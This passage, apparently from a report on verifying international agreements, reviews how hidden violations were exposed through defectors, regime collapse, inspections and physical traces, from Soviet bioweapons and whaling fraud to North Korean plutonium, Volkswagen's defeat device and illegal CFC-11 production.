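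The programme grew to employ about 70,000 scientists and technicians, according to Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat. *Bioweapons from Russia*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that some 40,000 of them worked for Biopreparat and 15,000 for the military, and that the non-military part alone had 47 facilities.

The organisers kept the secret by giving most of these people a false account of their own work. CISSM describes two cover stories. The first, for the local population, was that an institute did civilian research, which was true of about 15% of the work. The second, for staff who needed to know more, was that the institute was developing defences against germ weapons, which the convention allows. Only those with the highest clearance officially knew that the work was offensive. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, 30 of 4,200 staff had that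 clearance.

If the same proportion held everywhere, about 500 of the 70,000 officially knew what the work was for. Grimes's formula with the PRISM value gives a 97% probability of exposure within 14.5 years if all 70,000 knew, and 3% if 500 did. The number who understood was probably somewhere in between. Igor Domaradskij, a senior Biopreparat scientist, thought only a child could have failed to see the work's purpose. But the KGB told staff that the Americans were doing the same, and *Pravda* reported the convention's entry into force without printing the articles that contained the ban.

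#### What Western services suspected

The first specific evidence came from an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in April 1979, which killed at least 68 people. A Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt reported a germ accident that October, and early in 1980 it gave details of an explosion at a military installation. American analysts went back to satellite images and intercepts from the previous spring and, as Wampler and Blanton recount, found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site called Compound 19. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, but the CIA soon considered a release of anthrax spores the most logical explanation.

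Many outside scientists disagreed. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, to examine the evidence, and he doubted it because it came mostly from second-hand reports by Soviet doctors. An American professor living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. The US government also lost credibility by accusing Soviet allies of using a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, an accusation that proved unsubstantiated. In September 1988 the Federation of American Scientists' *A New Approach to Compliance with the CBW Treaties* called the evidence for the American charges "largely discredited". Meselson told a Senate hearing in 1989 that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation.

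Even proof of a leak would not have shown that the work was illegal, since a laboratory working on vaccines can also release anthrax. Legality depended on the purpose of the work. An institute director would know that purpose, but satellite images and intercepted messages contained little information about it.

#### What the defectors revealed

Vladimir Pasechnik directed one of Biopreparat's four main research institutes, in Leningrad. In 1989, while attending a scientific conference abroad, he asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) and most other accounts date the request to late October, though Zilinskas puts it in March. British intelligence verified his identity within hours and flew him to England.

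Pasechnik described a network that developed genetically altered germs under civilian cover. His obituary in The Guardian (2001) says that his institute had studied how to spread germs from cruise missiles, and that his team had produced a plague aerosol that survived outside the laboratory. American and British intelligence had correctly suspected a violation, but according to the Federation of American Scientists, the effort he revealed was ten times larger than either had estimated. Pasechnik told interviewers that for a long time he had not known his work broke the treaty, and that he had repeatedly tried to move some of it to civilian purposes.

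The British and American governments kept all this secret because Germany was about to reunify and they did not want to weaken the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. On 14 May 1990 their ambassadors delivered a private protest in Moscow. Alibek, who had not yet defected, took Biopreparat's written denial to the foreign ministry, where a deputy minister said he knew none of it was true. In August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, assured his American counterpart that the country had no biological weapons. Western experts visited some of the institutes in January 1991 and, Hoffman reports, left more suspicious.

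Advanced research continued after the programme was exposed and throughout these exchanges, and the programme ended only after the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991. Yeltsin told President Bush in February 1992 that the American accusations were correct, and that April he publicly acknowledged the programme and banned it. The programme's existence was therefore already public when Alibek defected in the autumn, but he added details about staff, production and organisation that Pasechnik could not have known.

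Some of Alibek's details need caution. His memoir, *Biohazard*, describes hundreds of tons of stockpiled anthrax. He also claimed that the Soviet Union had prepared SS-18 intercontinental missiles to carry germs, but CISSM notes that this claim was absent from his debriefings and that American intelligence does not believe it. A real insider can still be wrong on particular points, especially about another department's work or in a book written years later.

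Both men came from Biopreparat, so they knew much less about the defence ministry's institutes. As of 2006, Zilinskas knew of nobody from the ministry who had spoken truthfully about its part in the programme. Archives have not filled this gap either. The programme's official records remain secret, and the Kremlin papers that Hoffman published survive in the collection of Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee official, which is now at Stanford University. Russia has since officially gone back to denying that any offensive programme existed, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

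Sverdlovsk was easier to resolve. Meselson led a team there in 1992 and 1993 that examined autopsy slides and mapped where the victims had been. Nearly all had been inside a narrow plume downwind of Compound 19, and he reversed his earlier view in *Science* in 1994. He had the expertise and the method in the 1980s, but lacked access to the site and the autopsy slides.

If concealment began when the convention came into force in March 1975, the detection lag to Pasechnik's defection was about 14 and a half years, or 17 and a half counted from the signing in 1972. The first sign, the reports from Sverdlovsk, came four and a half to five years after the convention came into force. For almost a decade after that, Western governments held evidence that made them suspicious but did not convince independent experts.

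### Hussein Kamel and the documents on the chicken farm

In Iraq, by contrast, inspectors were already at work when an important insider defected. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare and give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its long-range missiles. The IAEA handled the nuclear inspections and found a hidden nuclear programme that year. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), was responsible for the biological and chemical weapons and the missiles.

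Iraq denied having had an offensive biological programme. UNSCOM concluded, partly by tracing imports of the growth media used to culture bacteria, that Iraq had produced biological weapons. It also established that the Al Hakam plant had been built to make biological agents and had operated before the war. According to Britain's Iraq Inquiry, UNSCOM confronted Iraq with its assessments in February 1995. On 1 July Iraq admitted producing biological agents in bulk, but denied putting them into weapons. *Iraq's Biological Weapons Program*, an account of the inspections, attributes the admission to UNSCOM's evidence and Iraq's wish to have sanctions lifted.

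On 8 August 1995 General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, left for Jordan. According to *UNSCOM*, the United Nations' chronology of the inspections, Iraq then withdrew the biological declaration it had just submitted and admitted to a far larger programme. It also gave inspectors a large collection of documents from a chicken farm, where it claimed Kamel had hidden them.

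| Programme | Known or admitted before 8 August 1995 | Added after the defection |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | UNSCOM had concluded that Iraq made weapons; Iraq admitted only bulk agent | Iraq admitted weapons and a far more extensive programme |
| Chemical | Iraq had declared a programme | Documents led to disclosures about production of the nerve agent VX |
| Missiles | Iraq had declared a programme | Iraq admitted greater progress in making long-range missiles itself |
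| Nuclear | Inspectors had uncovered a weapons programme | Documents led to further disclosures about developing a weapon |

The inspectors should get the credit for uncovering the biological programme, because they had established its existence and purpose months before Kamel defected. His defection produced the admission about weapons and most of the new information on the other three programmes. Robin Wright, a journalist interviewed by PBS, recalled that many inspectors had believed Iraq had given up most of its weapons and were ready to make recommendations on that basis. FAIR's *Star Witness on Iraq Said Weapons Were Destroyed* quotes UNSCOM telling the Security Council in 1999 that its work "must be divided into two parts", before and after the defection.

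Kamel's own testimony contributed less than this suggests. Asia Times' *Selective reading and choice friends* (2003) says he smuggled tons of documents out of Iraq, but according to the UN's chronology, the collection came from the Iraqi government. Inspectors received it on 20 August. UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995) records that the commission's chairman, Rolf Ekéus, met Kamel in Amman for about three hours on the evening of 22 August. Iraq had made its largest disclosures before Kamel told Ekéus anything. Its officials did not know what he would say, so they had good reason to speak first and blame him for the concealment.

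The threat of what a defector might reveal can thus push a concealer to disclose more, even if the defector says little. This works best when inspectors are present and can compare a hurried new declaration with the old ones. Even then, the Iraq Inquiry reports, UNSCOM remained convinced that Iraq was withholding some of the most important documents.

Iraq was required to declare its biological programme from April 1991. If the confrontation in February 1995 counts as exposure, the programme was exposed just under four years later. Iraq took about four years and four months to admit to the weapons it had denied having. Kamel returned in early 1996 after Baghdad assured him he would be safe, and the Iraqi secret services killed him.

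### Curveball

The main failure of this channel also concerned Iraq. In 1999 an Iraqi chemical engineer, Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, sought asylum in Germany. He told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in laboratories mounted on trucks. He claimed to have worked on them at Djerf al-Nadaf, southeast of Baghdad, and to have seen an accident that killed 12 people. Codenamed Curveball, he was the source for almost 100 American intelligence reports. In February 2003, six weeks before the invasion of Iraq, Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the account to the Security Council as eyewitness testimony.

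The laboratories did not exist. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded in 2005 that Curveball had fabricated his story, and in 2011 he told *The Guardian* that he had lied to help bring down the regime. He was convincing because he had worked as an engineer at the site. He could describe its buildings and name colleagues, and analysts took this as support for the rest of his story.

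Several checks would have exposed him, and some were available before the war. He described trucks driving in and out of a building, but satellite images showed a wall across their route. Analysts assumed Iraq had put up the wall to deceive satellites. UN inspectors who visited the site in February 2003 found that the wall was real. After the invasion, investigators spoke to people who had known him and learned that his employer had dismissed him in 1995, about when he claimed to have started working on the trucks. German intelligence had refused to let the Americans question him directly, and the one American who met him before the war had doubts about him afterwards.

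Powell also cited other sources, but a second source adds little if it is unreliable or merely repeats the first. The US Defense Intelligence Agency had marked one of these other sources, also an Iraqi defector, as a fabricator in May 2002. The defector's information still went into the speech because nobody had withdrawn the original report.

Analysts can roughly weigh such a source with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of hearing this account if the laboratories exist divided by the probability of hearing it if they do not. Suppose they start with a 30% belief in the laboratories (odds of 3 to 7) and give Curveball's account a ratio of 4. The odds become 12 to 7, or 63%. If they mistake three reports from him for three independent sources, they multiply by 4 three times and get odds of 192 to 7, or 96%. These numbers are invented, but the error is a real risk when one man generates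 almost 100 reports. An applicant for asylum also has a reason to tell a valuable story whether or not it is true, which pushes the ratio towards 1. Analysts also stop testing the story when they explain away a wall that contradicts it.

Pasechnik was also a single source who wanted asylum. But the British quickly confirmed that he was who he claimed to be, Western governments put his account to the Soviet leadership, and experts later visited the institutes. Alibek and other defectors then supported his account. An unconfirmed account from one insider seems enough to justify inspecting a named place, but not making a public accusation. If the inspectors find nothing where the source said they would, the rest of the account should be trusted much less.

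Governments can also misuse a good source by quoting only the parts that support their case. Kamel told his interviewers in 1995 that Iraq had destroyed all its biological, chemical, missile and nuclear weapons. FAIR, a media watchdog, points out that Powell cited Kamel's information without mentioning this. Kamel's statement could not rule out any laboratories built after he left, but it was relevant to whether old stocks remained, which he had been in a position to know.

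### Soviet whaling

After a regime falls, insiders can speak without leaving the country, and some of them have kept records. Soviet whaling is the clearest example. The International Whaling Commission (IWC) limited catches and protected the most depleted species, but for decades it relied on each country to report its own catch. From 1948, Soviet fleets killed huge numbers of protected and undersized whales, and the Soviet authorities sent the commission false catch reports.

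Yulia Ivashchenko and Phillip Clapham, two whale biologists, have worked with colleagues to reconstruct the true catch from surviving records.

| | Reported to the IWC | Actually killed |
|---|---|---|
| Humpback whales, Southern Hemisphere | About 2,700 | About 48,700 |
| All whales, Southern Hemisphere | About 186,000 | About 338,000 |
| All whales, worldwide | About 355,000 | About 534,000 |

The returns omitted a third of all the whales but 94% of the southern humpbacks, so the false figures were much easier to notice for that species than in the total. The returns also exaggerated catches of some legal species to disguise the illegal catches.

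True catch figures existed all along. The Soviet state set production targets for its whaling fleets and paid bonuses for exceeding them, so the ministry required honest internal reports. Biologists sailed on the factory ships and measured the carcasses. Some objected to the slaughter, but only to their superiors. In one account, a scientist warned the fisheries minister that their grandchildren might never see whales, and the minister replied that his grandchildren could not remove him from his job.

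The biologist Dmitri Tormosov stored catch records from one Antarctic fleet at home, reportedly in a potato cellar. Alfred Berzin, another biologist, who had studied whales in the Pacific, wrote a memoir that appeared after his death. In November 1993 Alexey Yablokov, a biologist who advised President Yeltsin on the environment, revealed the fraud at a marine mammal conference in Texas, and followed up with a letter to *Nature* in 1994. Tormosov, Berzin and two colleagues published corrected Antarctic figures through the IWC the next year.

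A first sign came some three decades earlier, in the early 1960s, when whaling stations in Australia and New Zealand ran out of whales and the reported catches could not explain why. Soviet fleets, which hunted some of the same humpbacks, had secretly killed about 25,000 in two Antarctic seasons, from 1959 to 1961. No outsider could prove it, and the fraud was exposed 45 years after it began.

The disclosure came too late to save any of those whales. An exchange of international observers from 1972 had made large-scale fraud much harder, and the illegal hunt had ended by about 1980. The usual weakness of regime collapse as a detection channel is that its timing depends on how long the regime survives, which has little to do with how well it hides violations, and a regulator cannot hasten it. If no other channel works, a state that is stable for 50 years can keep its secrets for that long.

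The collapse did provide reliable figures, both true and reported, for the same fleets in the same years. Scientists need such pairs to correct population estimates, and they can also be used to check whether a statistical test for false declarations would have worked. The chance to obtain such records may be brief, as Russia's renewed denials about biological weapons suggest, so it is safest to copy them early.

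### South Africa

A government can also disclose a secret during a political transition, without collapsing first. South Africa built six nuclear weapons during the 1980s. Its last white-minority government began dismantling them in July 1990, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and kept them secret until President F. W. de Klerk announced their existence in March 1993, a year before the country's first election open to all races. Outsiders had suspected a weapons programme since 1977, when a Soviet satellite found a test site in the Kalahari desert, but they did not know how many bombs the country had built.

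De Klerk announced the bombs about 13 years after South Africa built the first one, but the case is better coded as secrecy than as a false declaration, because South Africa had no treaty obligation to declare them when it built them. The case also may not be independent evidence for this channel. De Klerk's announcement, Yeltsin's admission about biological weapons and Yablokov's speech about whales all came within 20 months, at the end of the Cold War. Two of the three followed from the end of the Soviet Union, so together they are weak evidence of how often such openings occur.

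South Africa's disclosure was unusually open to checking. According to the National Academies, the government gave the IAEA a history of the programme and a list of the people involved, and let inspectors visit any relevant place and interview former staff. Inspectors easily confirmed that the declared highly enriched uranium, the explosive material in the bombs, was in storage, but found it much harder to confirm that there was no more of it.

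The inspectors used the enrichment plant's original records to recalculate its output day by day. For any period, the uranium-235 entering the plant has to equal the amount leaving it, either in the enriched product or in the depleted waste. A shortfall could mean that someone had hidden product. Their calculation indicated that the waste contained substantially more uranium-235 than the official accounts recorded, and measurements of sample cylinders confirmed it. This accounted for material that might otherwise have seemed to be missing.

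The IAEA found no evidence that the declaration was incomplete. Even though the government had opened its records, sites and staff to the inspectors, an uncertainty of just under 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium remained, or about 5% of the declared stock. The agency assumes that a state could make one bomb from roughly that amount.

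## Physical traces measured by inspectors and outside researchers

South Africa gave inspectors records that they could check against the uranium left in its waste. Physical traces matter most when the concealer gives inspectors nothing. A trace is whatever an activity leaves in its surroundings, such as dust, gas, heat or disturbed ground. It can reveal a hidden activity without anyone having to risk talking.

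A trace is useful if it meets three conditions. The activity must produce it unavoidably, or the concealer will suppress it after learning that someone is looking for it. Someone must be able to measure it in a place the concealer doesn't control, or the concealer can manipulate the result. It must also have few innocent causes, because each one gives the concealer an excuse. Each innocent cause raises the chance of seeing the trace when nothing is hidden, which pushes the likelihood ratio, used above for Curveball, towards 1.

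Handling nuclear material almost always leaves a trace. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Environmental Monitoring for Nuclear Safeguards* (1995), a study for the US Congress, concluded that filters can reduce the escape of tiny particles from an industrial process but never stop it. Inspectors collect the particles by wiping surfaces with very clean cloth. By the 1990s laboratories could identify uranium and plutonium isotopes in less than a billionth of a gram and analyse single particles a thousandth of a millimetre across.

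### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985, but its safeguards agreement with the IAEA took effect only in April 1992. The country made its first declaration on 4 May. At Yongbyon it had a small reactor, started in 1986, and a plant it called the Radiochemical Laboratory, which extracted plutonium from used reactor fuel. Officials said the plant had separated about 100 grams of plutonium from a few damaged fuel rods in a single campaign in spring 1990, far less than the several kilograms needed for a bomb.

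*North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) reports that inspectors sampled North Korea's plutonium, its waste, and the dust inside glove boxes where workers had handled freshly purified plutonium. Laboratories in Austria, elsewhere in Europe, and the United States then measured the isotopes.

In a reactor, uranium-238 that absorbs a neutron turns into plutonium-239. If the fuel stays in the reactor, some of the plutonium-239 absorbs further neutrons and becomes plutonium-240 and then plutonium-241. The proportions of these isotopes therefore show how heavily the reactor irradiated the fuel. Chemical separation does not change them, so plutonium and waste from the same fuel must have the same proportions.

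Plutonium-241 also works as a clock. It decays, with a half-life of about 14 years, into americium-241. Americium is a different element, so purifying the plutonium removes it and sets the clock to zero. After *t* years, the number of americium-241 atoms for each remaining atom of plutonium-241 is

e^(λt) − 1, where λ = ln 2 / 14.3 ≈ 0.048 per year

This gives about 5% after one year, 10% after two and 16% after three. If North Korea had told the truth, all the dust sampled in mid-1992 should have been close to 10%.

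| Measurement | What the declaration implied | What the laboratories found | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americium-241 in glove-box dust | One separation, in 1990 | Separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991 | There had been several campaigns |
| Share of plutonium-240 | The same in product and waste | Different in product and waste | The plant had processed other fuel |
| Irradiation of the fuel | The declared level | A higher level | The plant had separated more plutonium |

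North Korea replied that waste from a 1975 experiment had mixed with the newer waste, and that the IAEA had not accounted for uneven irradiation in the reactor. Albright reports that some American and IAEA officials thought this might explain a few of the inconsistencies, but not those in the glove boxes. North Korea supplied few operating records to support its account.

The ratios could show that the declaration was false, but not by how much, because a gram and a kilogram of the same plutonium have identical ratios. To estimate the quantity, Albright needed the mass of fuel that North Korea had processed. He calculated from the isotopes that each tonne of fuel had contained 0.27 to 0.30 kilograms of plutonium. The roughly 70 declared rods weighed about 450 kilograms in total, so they had contained about 0.13 kilograms of plutonium, part of which the plant had lost in processing. But the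 reactor had shut down for roughly 70 days in 1989, long enough to unload at least half of its 50 tonnes of fuel. Half the core would have contained about 7 kilograms of plutonium and the whole core about 14. The IAEA's low estimate, which assumed extra fuel from a small research reactor, was a few tens of grams. Its officials told North Korea in January 1993 that they could not rule out "grams or kilograms".

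Waste from the undeclared campaigns could have settled the matter. American satellite photographs taken over several years showed two probable waste sites that North Korea had disguised shortly before inspections began. It had covered one with earth and landscaping. At the other, it had piled soil around the lower floor of a two-storey building so that only one storey showed. Inspectors visited that building in September 1992, before they received this intelligence, and saw no sign of a basement. North Korea had earlier invited them to visit any site they liked, but it refused when they asked to return and take samples.

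The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) says that inconsistencies began to appear in July 1992, about two months after North Korea's declaration. That is a very short lag. Inspectors were already inside the plant, and North Korea probably did not realise how much they could learn from dust. On 1 April 1993 the IAEA's board declared the country in breach of its agreement. The board based this finding on North Korea's refusal to give access and information, and did not find that the country had hidden any particular quantity of plutonium.

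Inspectors had a second chance to measure the quantity in 1994, when North Korea unloaded the reactor. They wanted rods from specific places in the core. Rods that had been there since 1986 would have absorbed far more neutrons than replacements put in after the 1989 shutdown, but irradiation also varies with position, so inspectors could compare rods only if they knew where each one had been. North Korea unloaded the fuel quickly and offered samples from the storage pond instead. The IAEA declined because nobody could tell where in the core those rods had been. A decade later, the Nautilus Institute's *The North Korean Plutonium Stock, Mid-2005* (2005) could still estimate only that the undeclared amount was probably no more than about 10 kilograms.

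North Korea thus controlled access to the waste and the fuel, but not what its dust would reveal in a foreign laboratory.

### Iraq before and after the 1991 war

Throughout the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, to check its declared nuclear material. From 1982, Iraq was secretly developing a method of enriching uranium there. The inspectors did not enter undeclared buildings. Each year the agency reported no sign of diversion in Iraq, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Nuclear Inspection*.

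Davis and Kay, who both served as inspectors in Iraq after the war, defend the IAEA on this point in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992). They note that the safeguards covered declared material, and that although the agency could have demanded a special inspection, there is no record that any treaty member asked for one or offered evidence to justify it. By 1991 the programme employed an estimated 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers.

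Iraq's main enrichment method used calutrons, which the United States had built during the Second World War and then abandoned as inefficient. A calutron sends a beam of charged uranium through a magnetic field. The field bends the lighter uranium-235 more sharply than the uranium-238, so the two land in separate collectors. Foreign experts had not expected anyone to revive the old technique. Iraq could buy most of the parts freely, and it ordered the large magnet cores from Europe in a rough form that would not arouse suspicion.

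After its defeat, Iraq had to accept inspections anywhere in the country. The first team arrived in May 1991 and, according to the IAEA, soon located most of the declared material with Iraqi help. Meanwhile, Iraq was moving equipment and destroying buildings. By the time a second team arrived in June, the physics building at Tuwaitha was gone.

The dust was harder to remove, and samples from Iraq contained uranium with much less uranium-235 than the 0.7% in natural uranium or the roughly 0.3% that commercial enrichment plants typically leave in their waste. Only calutrons or lasers could have produced such depleted uranium. Material from the collector of a recovered calutron later proved to contain only 0.06%. The depletion therefore showed both that Iraq had enriched uranium and how, though experts took some time to believe it. Iraq admitted the programme in July, during the third inspection.

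The Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapon Program Profile* says Iraq declared that the machines had made about 1.3 kilograms of enriched uranium, most of it far below weapons grade. Davis and Kay give somewhat different figures for one of the sites, but on either account the output was small and still left enough particles for laboratories to find.

Other evidence supported the same conclusion. An Iraqi engineer who had fled the country described the calutron project. At Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, inspectors found a large empty building flanked by 132 one-megawatt transformers, which could supply far more power than an ordinary factory of that size would need. A data centre's electricity supply is a similar physical trace. On 28 June inspectors arrived without warning at a military compound near Fallujah, where guards refused them entry. From a water tower they saw about 100 trucks leaving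 by the back. They chased and photographed the convoy despite gunfire, and most of its cargo was calutron equipment from Tarmiya.

Several channels helped expose Iraq's calutrons. Davis and Kay say that the engineer's testimony made the puzzle much easier to solve, while the Office of Technology Assessment says the samples played a key part in disproving Iraq's cover stories. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported in 1991 that particles carried by released hostages had already hinted at calutrons, but that analysts had not thought them conclusive. A coding sheet should list intelligence services, a defector and inspectors as the channels for this case, with a lag of about nine years from 1982. It should also note that inspectors gained access only because Iraq had lost a war.

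Some traces in the samples also had innocent explanations. A scientist from an American laboratory apparently carried particles from his workplace to several Iraqi sites, where inspectors unknowingly collected them. Fallout from the Chernobyl accident appeared in some samples, and one building's concrete contained almost as much uranium as some ores. More careful handling and comparison with background levels largely solved these problems.

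IAEA staff told the Office of Technology Assessment that routine sampling in the 1980s would easily have exposed Iraq's programme. The office noted that Iraq might then have done the work elsewhere. Separate sites, however, would have cost more and might have been easier for satellites to spot. The IAEA made environmental sampling a standard measure in 1996, so a state can no longer assume that inspectors won't test the dust at a declared site.

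Physical traces could not reveal plans that Iraq had not carried out. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium*, outsiders learned only after Hussein Kamel's defection that Iraq had started a crash programme in 1990 to turn its safeguarded uranium into a bomb.

### Syria's reactor

Sampling at declared sites did not reveal the reactor that Syria was building near Dair Alzour, in the eastern desert. Syria had a safeguards agreement and a small declared research reactor near Damascus. American officials later estimated that construction at Dair Alzour began around 2001. Outer walls and a false roof disguised the building's shape, and since the reactor had not yet run, it gave off no heat or radioactive gas.

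Israel bombed the building on 6 September 2007. Syria cleared the wreckage, levelled the ground and put up a new building. In April 2008 the United States published its evidence, including photographs from inside the original building that showed parts of a reactor similar to North Korea's. ElBaradei, still head of the IAEA, complained that nobody had given his agency this information in time to inspect the site before the attack.

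Syria let inspectors visit the site once, in June 2008. Their samples contained particles of chemically processed natural uranium. Syria said the uranium came from Israeli missiles, which the agency considered unlikely. Syria refused to let inspectors return, examine the debris or visit three other places thought to be connected with the site, so the agency had to rely on satellite images, the dimensions of the building, its supply of cooling water, and information from member states.

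The IAEA concluded in May 2011 that the building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared, and its board found Syria in breach of its safeguards agreement the next month. Syria had accepted a rule requiring it to report a nuclear plant as soon as it decided to build one, which Iran had not done when the exiles named Natanz.

Confirmation came nearly four years after the bombing. The physical evidence was weak because an unused reactor contains no plutonium or fission products, and a few uranium particles could have come from elsewhere. Syria also controlled the site and had removed most of the evidence. Intelligence services uncovered the reactor, and inspectors confirmed it as far as they could. Questions about the uranium remained open much longer. In 2025 the agency reported that samples taken in 2024 at one of the three related locations contained many particles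 of processed natural uranium.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen controlled its official emissions results by programming its diesel cars to pollute less during tests. Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides (NOx), which pollute the air. Equipment in the exhaust can remove most of them, but running it fully uses extra fuel or a chemical that the driver has to refill. American regulators tested cars on laboratory rollers, using a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software recognised the test from the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the engine running time and the air pressure. It ran the pollution controls fully during tests and reduced them on the road. US law calls such software a defeat device.

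The researchers who exposed the fraud were not looking for it. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, wanted to show European legislators that diesel cars could be clean. So in November 2012 it asked for tests of diesel cars sold in America, where emissions limits were stricter, according to a timeline by Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the researchers. West Virginia University took on the work. It proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

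The ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.* describes tests of two Volkswagens and a BMW between March and May 2013, using portable equipment that measured the exhaust while the cars were moving. The researchers drove set routes through California's cities and other terrain. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometres, mainly on highways between California and Washington State. Two of the cars also went through a laboratory test at the California Air Resources Board, the state's pollution regulator.

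*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports the researchers' results. On the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the NOx limit and the other 5 to 20 times (summarised in WVU Today, *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles*, 2015). Both Volkswagens met the limit in the laboratory, and the BMW generally stayed near or below it on the road.

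High emissions on the road did not alone prove cheating. Hills, cold weather, hard acceleration and faulty parts can all raise them. In data compiled by ICCT (2014) from 97 trips by 15 modern diesel cars, covering more than 6,400 kilometres, emissions averaged about seven times the European limit. Cars designed to perform well only under test conditions could produce such results, whether or not their software recognised a test. Regulators had to rule out technical faults before they could accuse Volkswagen of installing a defeat device.

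| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 15 May 2014 | West Virginia University submits its final report, and regulators start asking Volkswagen for an explanation |
| December 2014 | Volkswagen blames technical problems and announces a voluntary recall to update the software |
| May 2015 | The California regulator starts testing repaired cars in the laboratory and on the road |
| July 2015 | It tells Volkswagen that the repair has made little difference |
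| 3 September 2015 | Volkswagen engineers admit to using a defeat device |
| 18 September 2015 | The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issues a notice of violation covering about 482,000 cars |

The failed recall was useful evidence because emissions stayed high even after Volkswagen corrected the faults it had blamed. But Volkswagen confessed only after the EPA and the California regulator said they would not approve its 2016 diesel models until it explained the emissions. The company had new cars waiting to be sold, so further delay became expensive.

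The affected models went on sale in 2008 and the report came out in May 2014, so detection took between five and six years. The EPA's notice came 16 months after the report. Anyone with a car and the equipment could have done the road test at any point in that time. Regulators had relied on a measurement that the manufacturer could predict, and unannounced tests under varied conditions would probably have exposed the difference sooner.

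### CFC-11

Manufacturers used the gas CFC-11 to make insulating foam until the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, required all countries to stop producing it by 2010. Countries reported almost no production after 2006. Once emitted, the gas can't be removed. It stays in the atmosphere for about half a century and spreads around the world, so scientists can measure it from remote stations without anyone's permission.

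Old foam goes on leaking CFC-11, so emissions did not stop when production did. Scientists estimate them by balancing the atmosphere's account:

yearly change in concentration = yearly emissions − concentration / lifetime

Between 2002 and 2012 the concentration averaged about 248 parts per trillion (ppt). The gas has a lifetime of 52 years, so natural processes removed about 4.8 ppt a year. The concentration fell by only about 2 ppt a year, so emissions must have added about 2.8 ppt a year. A few years later the concentration was about 231 ppt. Removal was then about 4.4 ppt a year and the concentration fell by only about 1 ppt a year, so emissions must have added about 3.4 ppt a year. Emissions had therefore risen by about a fifth when they should have been declining.

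*An Unexpected and Persistent Increase in Global Emissions of Ozone-Depleting CFC-11* (Montzka et al., 2018) did this calculation with much better data. It estimated that emissions had risen by 25% after 2012, or 13,000 tonnes a year, plus or minus 5,000.

They then considered innocent causes. Changes in the circulation of the upper atmosphere can slow the removal of the gas, and in the team's more detailed models the true rise could be as little as half the first estimate. But these changes could not easily explain all the evidence. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by about half, which indicated a new source in the north. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, CFC-11 had begun to rise and fall with other industrial chemicals, in air that seemed to come from eastern Asia. Faster demolition of old buildings might also release CFC-11, but demolition would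 have had to speed up by an implausible amount to explain the rise. The team concluded that somebody was probably producing the gas again.

That narrowed the search to a large region. In mid-2018 *The New York Times* and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, approached Chinese foam manufacturers. The campaign group reported that 18 companies in ten provinces had confirmed using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. These few conversations explained how and why companies used CFC-11, but could not establish how much of the global rise came from China. The Chinese government said its own inspections had found only limited illegal production.

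In *Increase in CFC-11 Emissions from Eastern China Based on Atmospheric Observations*, Rigby and colleagues (2019) estimated China's contribution to the global rise in emissions. They used frequent measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, two stations that receive polluted air from the mainland. When the concentration jumped, they used weather models to trace where the air had been. From many of these episodes, they estimated that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, plus or minus 3,000. This increase, most of which came from around Shandong and Hebei provinces, accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global rise. They could not locate the rest, partly because large areas of the world had no suitable station nearby.

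Later measurements supported both studies. In 2021 Montzka and colleagues reported that global emissions had fallen by about a quarter between 2018 and 2019, to roughly their 2008–2012 level. Park and colleagues found that emissions from eastern China had also dropped back. The timing suggests that publicity and Chinese enforcement stopped much of the production, though the measurements cannot show which mattered more.

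The illegal production was exposed about five years after emissions began to rise. In most historical cases the start date comes from an admission, but here it comes from atmospheric measurements. These show only when emissions rose noticeably, so smaller illegal production could have started earlier.

### Small activities and unidentified culprits

Smaller activities are harder to detect with any of these measurements. Emissions of 1,000 tonnes of CFC-11 a year from an illegal factory would have fallen within the uncertainty of the global estimate. A nearby station might detect them, but only if the wind carried them there. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that a small enrichment plant making material for one or two bombs a year could be quite hard to detect if it had good filters. The office also estimated that a small, well-controlled plant separating 8 kilograms of plutonium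 a year would release only about 2 milligrams of strontium-90 and 12 milligrams of carbon-14.

Sensitive instruments can find such quantities near the source, but an inspector has to know where to sample. Monitoring the air continuously across a whole country would require many stations and laboratory analysis of every sample. Monitoring rivers is cheaper, because inspectors can follow a positive result upstream. After the war, the IAEA sampled 50 river stations in Iraq every two years but ran no air stations because of the cost.

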